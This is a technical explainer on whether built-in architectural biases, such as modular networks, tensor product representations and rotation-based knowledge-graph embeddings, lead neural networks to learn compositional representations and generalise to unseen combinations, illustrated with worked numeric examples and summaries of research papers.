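# Do built-in architectural biases make neural networks learn compositional representations?

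## What compositional structure in a vector is, and how it is measured

A neural network turns each input, such as a picture or a sentence, into a vector (a list of numbers) and computes its answer from that vector. Pictures and sentences are made of parts that recur in other pictures and sentences. A representation has compositional structure when a regular rule builds the representation of the whole from representations of its parts. The general design of a neural network does not guarantee this structure, because a network can also represent each familiar whole with its own pattern. Some researchers therefore design networks with built-in places for parts and operations for combining them. Others use large networks and varied data, and let training find whatever structure the task needs. They disagree about whether the built-in design makes compositional structure more likely and whether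 it helps a network handle combinations that were not in its training data.

### Nine coloured shapes

Three colours (red, blue, green) and three shapes (square, circle, triangle) make nine combinations. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) uses the same colours and shapes to set out the problem. A network might train on pictures of six combinations, with the red circle, the blue triangle and the green square held out for testing. It would then have seen red things and circles, but never a red circle. If it still names both the colour and the shape correctly for the held-out combinations, it shows compositional generalisation, which is correct behaviour on combinations absent from training when training contained every part.

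Coverage means how many of the possible combinations, and which ones, appear in training. Here it is six out of nine, which is high. Uselis and colleagues tabulated noun-adjective pairs in LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images, and found that most cells in the table were empty. Phrases like "melted apple" rarely or never occur.

In a flat vector space, the designer has given no part, direction or operation a special role. For example, a network has a flat space if it compresses each picture into 500 numbers and training alone determines what the numbers represent. An architectural inductive bias is a preference for some solutions over others that comes from the network's design rather than its data. A designer might, for instance, split the network into two modules with separate parameters, one intended for colour and one for shape, and join their outputs into one vector. This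 makes it easier for the network to learn a code that separates colour from shape, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Both modules receive the whole picture, so the colour module's output may still carry some information about shape. Researchers therefore have to check whether the bias had its intended effect.

### Adding parts together

The simplest way to compose vectors is to add them. A set of vectors has linear factorisation when the vector for every combination of parts is the sum of one vector per part. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) gave this definition in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, a study of CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one shared space. They called such vectors "decomposable embeddings".

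Two-dimensional vectors are enough to see how it works. Let the colours be red = (2, 1), blue = (4, 0) and green = (0, 2), and the shapes square = (1, 1), circle = (2, 3) and triangle = (3, 5). Adding a colour to a shape gives:

- red square = (3, 2)
- blue square = (5, 1)
- blue circle = (6, 3)
- red circle = (4, 4)

Now suppose the red circle is missing. The other three vectors determine where it must be:

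red circle = red square + blue circle − blue square = (3, 2) + (6, 3) − (5, 1) = (4, 4).

The subtraction works because blue circle minus blue square cancels the colour and leaves (1, 2), the step from square to circle, which is the same for red things. Trager and colleagues prove that a set of vectors is linearly factored if and only if the difference between two combinations never depends on the parts they share. This is a strong condition, because nine factored vectors, for three colours and three shapes, span at most five dimensions, while nine unrelated vectors can span nine.

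The part vectors are not unique, because adding (1, 0) to every colour vector and subtracting it from every shape vector leaves all nine sums unchanged. Researchers avoid this ambiguity by averaging. The three blue vectors average to (6, 3), all nine average to (4, 4), and the difference, (2, −1), is what blue contributes relative to the other colours. For vectors that don't factor exactly, the same averages give the closest factored approximation.

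Linear factorisation is also weaker than a disentangled code, in which each factor has its own component. In the example, going from red to blue changes both numbers, by +2 and −1, so a single direction represents colour, but neither number does so alone.

### What a sum leaves out

A picture of two objects can be represented by adding the objects' vectors. A red circle with a blue square gives (4, 4) + (5, 1) = (9, 5). A blue circle with a red square gives (6, 3) + (3, 2) = (9, 5). The two pictures get the same vector because the sum records which colours and shapes are present but not which colour belongs to which shape. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out the same problem in sentences, where cats + chase + dogs gives the same vector as dogs + chase + cats because the order of addition doesn't change the sum.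 Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made a general case against neural networks as models of the mind, based on difficulties of this kind. They observed that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John", whereas someone who had memorised English from an enormous phrase book could know either sentence without the other. They called this property of human understanding systematicity. Their explanation was that the two thoughts consist of the same constituents in a different arrangement, and that thinking is sensitive to the arrangement. Networks, in their view, had only units exciting and inhibiting one another. They considered adding separate features for John-as-subject and John-as-object, but rejected the idea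 because these features would be no more related to each other than either is to "has a handle". Systematicity would remain unexplained, and once sentences contained several clauses, the number of features would climb towards the number of sentences. They granted that a network could implement a symbolic machine, but argued that the explanation would then lie in the symbolic machine, with the network merely serving as its hardware.

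The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky answered this challenge with the tensor product representation (TPR), a way of writing roles and fillers into vectors. He had described it at a conference in 1987, and in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) he says that the work "began as a response to this attack". He accepted that networks need constituents but denied that supplying them turns a network into mere hardware for symbolic rules, which he thought would make it as brittle as the symbolic systems of the time. He wanted processing to remain a parallel weighing of many soft constraints, over vectors that can also be described symbolically. In 1994, *On being systematically connectionist* still found it "generally unclear" whether the models proposed since 1988, including Smolensky's, had met the challenge. David Chalmers noticed a weakness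 in the challenge itself in 1993, which Russin, Williams and colleagues recount in *From Frege to ChatGPT* (2024). The challenge relies on features that all networks share, including those that implement a symbolic machine, so it would imply that these lack systematicity too.

### Binding and unbinding

A role is a position in a structure, such as subject, and a filler is the item that occupies it, such as cats. In a TPR every filler has a vector f and every role has a vector r. The tensor product f ⊗ r multiplies each number in f by each number in r, which gives a small table of products. The representation of the whole structure is the sum of these tables over all its role–filler pairs:

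structure = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

This example omits the verb from "cats chase dogs" because it plays the same part in both versions of the sentence. The vectors are cats = (1, 2), dogs = (3, 1), subject = (1, 0) and object = (1, 1). Each row of a table corresponds to one number in the filler vector, and each column to one number in the role vector.

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| cats ⊗ subject | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
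| dogs ⊗ object | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Sum: "cats chase dogs" | 4, 3 | 3, 1 |
| Sum: "dogs chase cats" | 4, 1 | 3, 2 |

The two sentences now have different representations. With these role vectors, the first column, (4, 3), is cats + dogs for both sentences, and only the second column differs.

Unbinding reverses binding, here to recover the subject of the sentence. It uses a vector that gives 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role when the matching numbers are multiplied and the products added. The vector (1, −1) works because it gives 1 with (1, 0) and 0 with (1, 1). Applied to the rows of "cats chase dogs", it gives 4 − 3 = 1 for the first and 3 − 1 = 2 for the second. The result, (1, 2), is exactly the vector for cats.

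Smolensky proved that such an unbinding vector exists for every role as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. A simpler method uses the role vector itself in place of the unbinding vector. With (1, 0) it returns (4, 3), which is the vector for cats plus the whole vector for dogs. How much of dogs gets mixed in depends on the angle between the two role vectors, and none does when they are at right angles.

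Exactness requires a large table. Twenty independent roles need role vectors of at least twenty numbers each, so with fillers of 300 numbers, the table has at least 6,000 entries. Nesting one structure inside another multiplies the size again.

A TPR is a sum with one term per role, so it is linearly factored over a fixed set of roles. It adds a relation between the terms, since the vectors for cats-as-subject and cats-as-object contain the same filler. Fodor and Pylyshyn found this relation missing from separate features. Even if training never showed dogs as a subject, the formula specifies what the vector for dogs-as-subject should be.

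### Two claims about a built-in bias

When a designer says that an architecture "makes a network compositional", this can mean that the bias makes compositional structure appear in the vectors or that it improves results on held-out combinations. People often confuse these two claims, though they are easy to distinguish. Russin and colleagues retell an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans, a toy language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One speaker knows twenty word meanings and a rule for combining them, while another has memorised the meanings of all hundred sentences, and the two behave identically on those sentences. Evans proposed teaching both speakers a new name in one sentence and seeing who understands it in the others. A held-out test does something close to this with a network.

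The measure for the second claim is held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on combinations absent from training. Structure is harder to measure, and researchers use several methods whose results don't always agree.

The most common measure is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read one part, such as colour, from the network's finished vectors. A successful probe shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but it shows little about how the parts combine. In 2025 experiments, Uselis and colleagues trained networks on between a quarter and three quarters of the combinations. Probes could read the parts perfectly from these networks' vectors, but the networks themselves got only 60 to 80% of unseen combinations right. The probes had trained on examples of every combination, including those held out from the networks, which made their task much easier than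 the networks'.

A stricter method fits the additive form and measures what is left over. Researchers find the part vectors by averaging, predict every combination as a sum, and compute

R² = 1 − (squared distances from the vectors to their predictions) / (squared distances from the vectors to their overall mean),

with both sets of distances summed over all the examples. A score of 1 means perfect factorisation. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, scored pretrained image models this way, after discarding directions irrelevant to the parts in question and rescaling the rest so that a few large ones could not dominate. CLIP and its relatives scored about 0.4 to 0.6. Random baselines scored between 0.12 and 0.42 depending on the dataset, so a bare R² of 0.4 means little until one knows what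 chance would give. Models with higher scores also did better on held-out combinations. That is a correlation across models that differ in many other ways too.

To test for roles and fillers, McCoy and colleagues train an explicit TPR to imitate a network's vectors. They then feed the imitations to the rest of the network in place of the originals and check whether it still gives the right output. This seems a better test than measuring only the distance between the imitations and the originals, because the size of an error may not reflect how much it affects the output. They report good fits in ordinary networks that were not designed to contain TPRs.

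*Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (2019) generalises the fitting idea to any combining operation the researcher chooses, but notes that an operation flexible enough to memorise every whole will trivially fit anything. All these scores therefore depend on a supplied list of parts and a supplied rule for combining them. A network that combines colour and shape in a regular but non-additive way would get a poor additive score. Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026) object to this dependence in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* and propose a definition based on compression, under which an object has compositional structure to the extent that the best short description of the whole contains patterns missing from the best short descriptions of its parts. This quantity cannot be computed exactly, so they approximate it. The relative scores are probably more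 useful for judging a built-in bias, since the designer has already specified the intended parts and rule.

### Why one can hold without the other

Suppose we train one classifier for colour and one for shape on three of the four earlier vectors for red and blue squares and circles, holding out the red circle. Each classifier uses the straight boundary that leaves the widest gap between its two classes, which is the boundary the usual training method reaches on data like these. The shape classifier labels a vector "circle" if its first number plus twice its second exceeds 9.5. We consider three places where the network might have put the red circle.

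| Red circle at | Probes trained on all four | R² of the additive fit | Reading when held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | perfect | 1.00 | red circle |
| (4, 8) | perfect | 0.88 | red circle |
| (3, 3) | perfect | 0.95 | red square |

The probes give the same results in all three cases. R² differs between them, but it ranks the last two in the wrong order. The vector at (3, 3) scores higher because it is closer to its predicted position, even though it falls just on the wrong side of the boundary. The vector at (4, 8) is far from its predicted position, but in a direction that doesn't take it across the boundary.

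So good results on a single held-out test don't require exact factorisation, but meeting a stricter standard does. Uselis and colleagues (2026) count a system as generalising only if it succeeds from every permitted training set and its classifiers assign the same probabilities whichever set they were trained on. They prove that, for parts with two values each and linear classifiers trained in the standard way, the vectors must then be linearly factored, with the steps for different parts at right angles. The converse also holds. The vectors in the example meet this condition, since the colour step (2, −1) and the shape step (1, 2) are perpendicular. With the misplaced red circle at (4, 8), they no longer do. If the blue circle is then held out instead, a shape classifier trained on the other three vectors classifies it as a square. A good score on one set of held-out combinations may therefore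 depend partly on which combinations the researchers chose.

The theorem takes the vectors as given and concerns the linear classifiers that read them. In a deep network, the layers that produce the vectors have never processed a red circle either, and later layers may not use the factored form, so the network can fail on new combinations even when its code looks well factored. A high R² in a network with separate modules also doesn't show that the modules produced it, because varied training data can have the same effect. To test whether a bias produces factored codes or helps with new combinations, researchers need to compare the network with one that lacks the bias but is trained on the same combinations and tested on the same held-out ones.

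## Modular networks and the argument that structure saves training examples

Dividing a network into modules is perhaps the simplest way to build structure into it. The usual reason for doing so is that a modular network should need fewer training examples. The argument runs as follows:

1. The target, meaning the function that the network should learn, is compositional. Each of its parts depends on only some of the inputs, and a fixed rule combines the parts into an answer.
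2. The modular architecture can express the target, and it excludes many rivals that fit the training data equally well.
3. Training finds the target among the functions that the architecture still allows.
4. So the modular network needs fewer examples than a monolithic one, which has no separate modules.

The argument predicts only that monolithic networks will need more data than modular ones to generalise, not that they can't. With enough training tasks, they sometimes do. Designers have some control over what an architecture can express but much less over what it learns in training, and most of the evidence against the argument concerns training.

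### A million cells or three hundred

Suppose a task has six inputs with ten possible levels each, which makes 1,000,000 combinations. An arbitrary function is a table with one cell per combination, and even someone who knew 999,999 of the cells couldn't work out the last. Now suppose the answer is the sum of three numbers, one depending only on inputs one and two, another on three and four, and another on five and six. A module for each pair needs a table of 10 × 10 = 100 cells, so the three modules need 300 cells in total.

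The number of examples falls almost as far. A training set could contain any one combination, the 99 others that differ from it only in the first pair of inputs, and the corresponding 99 for each of the other two pairs. These 1 + 3 × 99 = 298 examples determine the sum for all 1,000,000 combinations, by the same kind of subtraction that located the missing red circle earlier. With examples drawn at random, it would take about 600 for every cell to come up at least once. If the training data gave the three numbers separately instead of their sum, 100 well-chosen examples would be enough, because each would fill one cell in each of the three tables. Networks with a separate encoder for each attribute of an image rely on the same saving.

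This network needs fewer training examples because its modules can't represent some interactions between inputs. For example, the effect of changing input one can never depend on the value of input three. If the target function includes such an interaction, or if the designer has paired the inputs wrongly, more data won't correct the error.

A designer who didn't know the pairing could still do well in principle. There are only 15 ways to divide six inputs into three pairs, so they could fit all 15 and check each against a few further examples. Gradient descent, the usual training method, instead changes all the weights a little at a time in whatever direction reduces the error, which may not lead to the right pairing.

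### The same argument for continuous inputs

In *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024) extended this reasoning from tables to functions of continuous inputs. They replaced the network with a linear model, which has an adjustable weight for each feature of the input in a long list. The target uses infinitely many features, with weights that tend to get smaller down the list, but the model has weights for only the first p. Training picks the set of weights that best fits the examples. If several sets fit equally well, it picks the one with the smallest sum of squares.

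How well this works depends on how much of the target lies beyond the first p features. Boopathy and colleagues assumed that this share is

(p + 1)^(−1/Ω^m),

where m is the number of input dimensions and Ω is a constant greater than 1. They chose this form because earlier work had found that a general function of m inputs has a number of free parameters that grows exponentially with m. When they fitted the model to the errors of real networks, they got Ω = 1.57. With 1,000 features, the share out of reach is then about 6% for two input dimensions, 48% for five and 89% for nine. In this model, the number of examples needed to reach a given error grows roughly exponentially with m.

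They then gave the target a modular form:

y(x) = (1/√k) × [y₁(U₁ᵀx) + … + y_k(U_kᵀx)].

Each U is a projection that reduces the m inputs to b numbers, and each module y₁ to y_k receives only those b numbers. In the table example, m is 6, b is 2, k is 3, and each projection selects two of the inputs. A projection can also mix inputs, for instance by taking 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the fourth.

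If the network has the same form as the target, b (the count of numbers per module) replaces m (the count of task inputs) in the formula for the share out of reach. With b = 2 and 1,000 features, that share stays at 6% whether the task has six inputs or 600. Boopathy and colleagues proved that the test error doesn't depend on m once there are more examples than parameters.

This independence is not quite complete, since the number of examples must still grow in proportion to the number of inputs, though this is far better than exponential growth. This is because the proof assumes that p is larger than m × b, the number of entries in a projection, and the result holds only when there are more examples than parameters.

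A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes that training succeeds. A formula directly gives the best weights for a linear model, but a real modular network has to learn its projections and the functions that use them at the same time. Gradient descent can then settle on weights that no small change improves but that are still far from the best ones.

### Helping the modules find their inputs

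Their first experiment showed the difference. The target was a sum of sine waves. Each module's waves ran along their own random direction in the input space, so each module needed only one number as input. Although this task is ideal for a modular network, the modular network did worse than the monolithic one with ordinary training.

Boopathy and colleagues therefore designed a rule that chooses the projections before the main training begins. It starts from a random projection and measures how large the weights would have to be to fit the training answers exactly using only what that projection passes on. If the projection is wrong, some examples look nearly identical through it but have very different answers, and only large weights can pull them apart. The measure is

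yᵀK⁻¹y,

where y lists the answers and K records how similar each pair of examples looks through the projection. Gradient descent then adjusts the projection to make this number smaller. The procedure runs once for each module, from a different random start each time, and afterwards the whole network trains on the task as usual.

With this rule, the modular network needed fewer examples on the sine-wave task than either of the others, and it did nearly as well as a network that had the true directions from the start. Two further tests gave these results:

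| Test | Monolithic | Modular, ordinary training | Modular, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine waves that depend on distance from a point, five dimensions (test loss, lower is better) | 1.302 | 0.555 | 0.393 |
| Compositional CIFAR-10, six images, held-out class combinations (accuracy) | 42.56% | 45.26% | 49.90% |

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and aeroplanes. In Compositional CIFAR-10, each input is several of these photographs joined into one, and the network has to name the class of every photograph. Accuracy is the average over the individual photographs, so random guessing would give 10%.

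These gains are real, but they probably have little to do with new combinations. Boopathy and colleagues also ran the six-image task without holding out any combinations. Six images from ten classes make a million possible combinations, and there were a million training examples, so about 63% of the combinations in that test would have occurred in training. The three networks scored 42.92%, 45.66% and 50.49%. Each network, including the monolithic one, therefore lost less than one percentage point when all the combinations were new. The modular network was mainly better at learning to recognise single photographs from the same amount of data. Part of the reason may be that the designer also gave all its modules identical weights, so that photographs in every position trained the same classifier.

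They acknowledge that in practice the number of examples needed still rose with dimension, which they attribute to the difficulty of optimising modular networks. The theorem describes what a matching modular network could achieve, and their rule gets closer to that performance without reaching it.

### Modules that fail to specialise

Two earlier studies had already pointed to training as the weak step, and Boopathy and colleagues cite both as the reason for their rule.

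In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) tested whether modules form in ordinary networks without being designed in. They trained a network, froze its weights, and then trained a mask that switched off every weight that a chosen part of the task didn't need. In one experiment the network had to compute two sums, a + b and c + d (both modulo 100), using separate input and output units for each. It could have used one adder for both, and the feedforward network received the pairs one at a time to make this possible. Instead, the networks learned addition separately for each pair. When the researchers removed the weights that the first sum needed, the feedforward network still got 94% of the second sums right, but only 20% of the first. For an LSTM, a network that processes its input in steps, the figures were 100% and 2%.

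Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing is the difficulty. To use one adder for both sums, a network has to bring each pair of numbers to it in the same form and then send the result to the correct output. In an ordinary network the same weights carry information and transform it, and weights that only carry it seem hard to learn. They found similar duplication on SCAN, where a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions. Some weights were necessary only for particular combinations of commands, even though the same rules applied to other combinations. Training didn't produce sharing unaided, which is a reason to build it into the architecture.

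Building modules in doesn't solve the problem, however. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, trained about 20,000 models on artificial tasks in which they knew the correct division of labour. Each example came with a marker that said which of several rules applied. In the simplest tasks, rule c gave the answer α_c x₁ + β_c x₂, with different values of α and β for each rule. The number of rules ran from 2 to 32, and every modular network had exactly one module per rule. The researchers compared four designs:

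- a monolithic network
- a modular network that learned from the whole input which modules to use
- a modular network that learned this from the rule marker alone
- a modular network in which the researchers assigned each rule to its own module

The network with assigned modules won most of the comparisons, and its advantage was largest when there were many rules. The modular networks that had to learn the assignment usually beat the monolithic ones, but often only slightly. Attending only to the marker helped somewhat but didn't close the gap. The learned assignments also got worse as the number of rules increased, even though a good assignment would have been most useful when there were many rules.

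Part of the problem was collapse, in which some modules do little or nothing while others handle several rules. Mittal and colleagues measure it by multiplying the least-used module's share of the work by the number of modules, then subtracting the result from 1. With four modules, an equal share is 25%, which gives a score of 0. If the least-used module handles 5% of the inputs, the score is 1 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.8, and if it handles none, the score is 1.

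Lack of data can't explain these failures, because every training step used new examples, as many as the network needed. The modular networks could also express the correct solution, so the remaining explanation is training. However, the researchers didn't tune the settings for each model, and careful tuning might have narrowed the gap. They tested generalisation with larger input values and longer sequences instead of held-out combinations, so the study provides more evidence about specialisation than about compositional generalisation.

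Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, explain why collapse is hard to escape once it begins. A module that responds slightly more strongly than the others receives more examples, and the extra training makes it respond more strongly still. If one of k equal modules ends up receiving every example, the layer uses only 1/k of its capacity.

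They counter this by adding two terms to the training objective. One rewards a clear choice of module for each input, and the other rewards even use of the modules across many inputs. A network could satisfy the first alone by sending every input to the same module, or the second alone by spreading every input over all of them. On ImageNet-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, a small network trained with both terms stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's accuracy. It sent classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, to the same module about three times as often as expected by chance, although the routing terms did not use the class labels.

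So training can produce specialised modules if the objective rewards them. But giving dogs their own module divides the examples into groups, while the argument about saving examples depends on dividing each example into parts. Rossigneux and Haroun didn't test new combinations of parts.

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) reports that even when a network's modules are kept fairly separate physically, they can show almost no specialisation in what they do. Separation reliably produced specialisation only when the connections between modules were very sparse.

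### When a shortcut is available

In *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2023) worked out mathematically what prevents specialisation in a simple case. They used deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear steps between them, so equations can describe the whole course of training.

The example has eight objects, one for every combination of two sizes, two shapes and two colours. The input contains the three features, each coded as +1 or −1, and a private label for each object, which is a unit active only for that object. The outputs also include both features and private labels. A network can therefore compute an object's size from the size feature, from the private labels, or from a mixture, and all three fit the training data. Only the size feature helps with a new object, because that object's private label was never active in training.

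If the network used only the features, it could learn this part of the task from few objects. Three random objects are enough 57% of the time, and four are enough 91% of the time. Three fail when two of them are opposites in every feature. A network that also has to learn the private labels needs all eight.

Jarvis and colleagues proved that a dense network, in which all inputs and outputs share the same hidden layer, does not separate the two routes on any dataset in this family. Gradient descent learns the strongest correlations first. Large objects share the size feature, but their private labels also correlate with being large, so the network learns to use both together. Giving the two kinds of output separate hidden layers reduces the mixing but doesn't remove it, because the private labels still enter the module that should handle the features. Only a complete partition of inputs and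 outputs produced what Jarvis and colleagues call a systematic mapping.

Their definition of systematic is strict, since any influence from the private labels counts as a failure, but the practical effect of that influence can be modest. Suppose a dense linear network starts from very small weights and trains on four of the eight objects, chosen so that the three features are balanced and uncorrelated. If each private label has a strength of 1, the equations imply that the size feature contributes 80% of the network's size output on the training objects and the private labels contribute 20%. For each of the four unseen objects, the network then gives the right size at 80% of the target strength. A classifier that used only the sign of the output would make no mistakes.

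Jarvis and colleagues also tested convolutional networks, a standard design for images, on pictures of three handwritten digits side by side. The networks had to name each digit and give the whole number, from 0 to 999, as one of a thousand unrelated labels. When a single network did both, the whole-number task interfered with the digit task. When each task had its own layers, the test error on the digits fell almost to zero.

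They present this as support for modular design, but the two halves of the split network share nothing, so the half that names digits is in effect an ordinary network trained on digits alone. That half generalised well. The experiment therefore shows that a competing task can disrupt a compositional solution, but not that a network needs modules to find one.

### What it costs to discover the modules

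In all these cases, someone who knows the right partition can build it in. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, asked whether a network could learn the partition itself. Their task had four inputs and four outputs, and each output was a different nonlinear function of one input. A modular solution would keep the four channels separate throughout. Ordinary training produced networks that mixed the inputs in the early layers and unmixed them later. These networks fit the training data as well as modular ones would, and there are vastly more ways to mix and unmix the inputs than to keep them separate.

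The connections separated into four groups when the researchers added random noise that was larger for more active units, but not when the noise had a constant size. The researchers attribute the difference to what each kind of noise penalises. Constant noise penalises the sum of the squared weights, which mixing the channels doesn't change. Noise that grows with activity penalises each unit's squared outgoing weights multiplied by its activity, which favours units that respond to only a few inputs. Adding this second penalty directly to the training objective worked as well as the noise. Too much noise made the groups clearer but the answers less accurate.

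Qian and colleagues found that the number of examples needed for the modules to emerge grows exponentially with the number of independent parts in the task, so a network that discovers its modules this way needs the large amount of data that the modules were supposed to make unnecessary. Networks that were already modular before training on a new task did generalise well beyond the training data. In their experiments, then, needing fewer examples depended on having the right partition in advance. This may be a limit of the method, since the count of 15 pairings suggests that a direct search could find a partition without much data.

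### Evolved wiring with retrained weights

A designer could go further and supply the complete wiring of a network already known to contain a compositional solution. Picbreeder provides such networks. Users of this online system picked the images they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm mutated and recombined the small networks that generated them. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour.

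*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compared some of these evolved networks with networks trained by gradient descent to draw the same pictures. The pictures could match closely even when the networks' internal representations were very different. The evolved networks had distinct, reusable features, while in the trained networks the same regularities were spread over many overlapping units.

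The evolved networks are also unusually sparse, so their wiring might make these features possible. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. They kept the wiring of an evolved network, gave the remaining weights new random values and retrained them with Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent. The structure only partly returned. Many retrained units showed vertically symmetric patterns, which suit a picture of a skull, but the researchers describe the result as fragile, and training never recovered the original solution.

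This directly tests whether training finds a solution that the architecture can express. The original weights prove that the wiring can hold a compositional solution, so a lack of expressive power can't explain a failure to recover it. Do and colleagues attribute the failure to local minima, where no small change to the weights reduces the error. The evidence comes mainly from looking at pictures of what each unit computes, and a network that draws a single image can't be tested on new combinations. The experiment therefore provides evidence on whether a bias produces compositional structure, but doesn't show whether more of that structure would have improved generalisation.

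They had more success by letting training influence the wiring. They trained a dense network to draw the skull, removed one unit from each pair in the same layer with very similar activity, and trained again. After repeated rounds, 343 of the 5,477 weights remained, and the remaining units had clearer and more symmetric patterns. Other pruning methods that left a similar number of weights didn't have this effect, so the choice of connections seems to have mattered more than their number.

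Their numerical scores are harder to interpret. The researchers change one weight at a time and have a vision-language model compare the new picture with the old. The score is the share of weights that pass this test. According to the main text, a weight passes if the picture still shows the same object. But in the prompt given in the appendix, the researchers ask the model whether the picture has changed in a meaningful way, a question that sometimes has the opposite answer.

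The successful cases were also narrow. The network that drew the skull needed 12 layers, and the clear features disappeared with 11 or 13. The best depth differed from picture to picture. When the researchers used the same pruning method to train one network to draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple, they found no compositional features.

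## Embeddings and layers with a built-in algebra

A designer can also keep the network in one piece and fix in advance the operation that combines its vectors. Each operation has its own rules. For example, adding 3 and then 5 gives the same result as adding 5 and then 3, and turning a wheel back by 40° undoes a turn of 40°. A network that has to use an operation follows its rules without having to learn them. But if the task follows different rules, the network still has to use the built-in ones.

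### Facts as operations on vectors

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (France, has capital, Paris). Such graphs are usually incomplete, and link prediction is the task of finding the missing facts. A knowledge-graph embedding represents every entity as a vector and every relation as an operation, and uses them to score any triple. Training raises the scores of known facts and lowers those of altered ones, such as (France, has capital, Rome). The test facts are mostly new combinations of familiar entities and relations, so link prediction tests compositional generalisation, although a model can also reach the right answer through simpler regularities in the data.

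RESCAL, which Nickel and colleagues introduced in 2011, places few limits on the operation. Its score for head h and tail t is

hᵀRt = the sum of R_ij × h_i × t_j over all i and j.

This model weights each entry in the table of products h ⊗ t, the same kind of table a TPR uses. The table of weights, R, represents the relation. With vectors of 128 numbers, each relation needs 128 × 128 = 16,384 weights. Wang, Gemulla and Li show in *On Multi-Relational Link Prediction with Bilinear Models* that many other models are constrained versions of this one. DistMult, for example, keeps only the diagonal of R, and ComplEx does something similar with complex numbers.

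In TransE (2013), a relation is a vector r that the model adds to the head vector h, and the score is higher the closer h + r is to the tail vector t. *RotatE* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2019) replaces the addition with a rotation. Each coordinate of an entity is a complex number, a point in a plane with a distance from the origin and an angle. A relation turns each coordinate of the head by its own fixed angle, so a relation over 1,000 coordinates needs only 1,000 angles. The score again depends on how close the result is to the tail.

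### Working with angles

A relation is symmetric if it always holds in both directions, as "similar to" does between words. Applying its rotation twice must lead back to the start, so the angle in each coordinate has to be 0° or 180°. If "large" is at 30° in one coordinate, a half turn leads to "big" at 210°, and another half turn leads back to "large". TransE adds a vector instead of rotating, and the only vector that leads back to the start when added twice is zero, which would put "large" and "big" in the same place.

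Suppose "mother" is a turn of 70° and "husband" a turn of 40°. If Ann is at 10°, her mother Beth is at 80° and Beth's husband Carl is at 120°. The inverse relation, "wife", is a turn of −40°, which leads from Carl back to Beth. If a mother's husband is the father, "father" should be a turn of 70° + 40° = 110°. That turn leads from Ann to Carl, so the model can predict that Carl is Ann's father even if this fact was missing from the training data.

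Sun and colleagues checked whether trained models learn such angles. In a model of WordNet, a database of relations between English words, the angles for "similar to" were all close to 0° or 180°, and the angles for "hypernym" (a more general word) and "hyponym" (a more specific one) cancelled out. In a model of Freebase, a large collection of general facts, they found three relations about awards whose angles added up as composition requires. The training objective did not include any of these patterns, and the model learned them from the facts using the only operation it had.

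### When the order matters

This method fails when the order of the relations matters, because 70° + 40° equals 40° + 70°. If Ann marries Dan, he is at 10° + 40° = 50° and his mother is at 50° + 70° = 120°, the same position as Carl. The model gives the husband of Ann's mother and the mother of Ann's husband the same vector, so it can't distinguish her father from her mother-in-law. Using more coordinates doesn't help, because the angles add in the same way in each of them. *Block-Diagonal Orthogonal Relation and Matrix Entity for Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2024) gives the related example of a father's mother and a mother's father.

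An operation is commutative if the order of its steps makes no difference. Rotations in a plane and the additions in TransE are both commutative, and training on more data cannot change this. A sentence model has the same limitation if its operation ignores word order.

One remedy is to allow reflections as well, as *Relation Embedding with Dihedral Group in Knowledge Graph* (2019) does. Let "mother" be a quarter turn, which takes (x, y) to (−y, x), and let "spouse" be a reflection, which takes (x, y) to (x, −y). If Ann is at (2, 1), the two orders give:

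- mother, then spouse: (2, 1) → (−1, 2) → (−1, −2)
- spouse, then mother: (2, 1) → (2, −1) → (1, 2)

With non-commutative operations, the embeddings of someone's mother's husband and husband's mother can be different. *NagE* (2020) argues that relation embeddings should use non-commutative operations in general, since these can include commutative ones as a special case. *SpaceE* (2022) and RESCAL both use full matrices, which may or may not commute. But nothing in RESCAL forces the matrix for "father" to be the product of those for "mother" and "husband", so the model would have to learn this from the data.

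Allowing for order doesn't remove every mismatch. An ancestor's ancestor is also an ancestor, so applying "ancestor" twice should have the same effect as applying it once. If the relation is encoded as a rotation by an angle θ, then θ + θ = θ, and the only solution is 0°. *Group Representation Theory for Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2019) points out that the same problem arises whenever the operations form a group, because every operation in a group has an inverse that undoes it. All relations of this type would therefore get the same code, whether they concern ancestors or the parts of a machine. A matrix without an inverse avoids the problem. For example, a matrix that sets the second coordinate to zero has the same effect applied once or twice.

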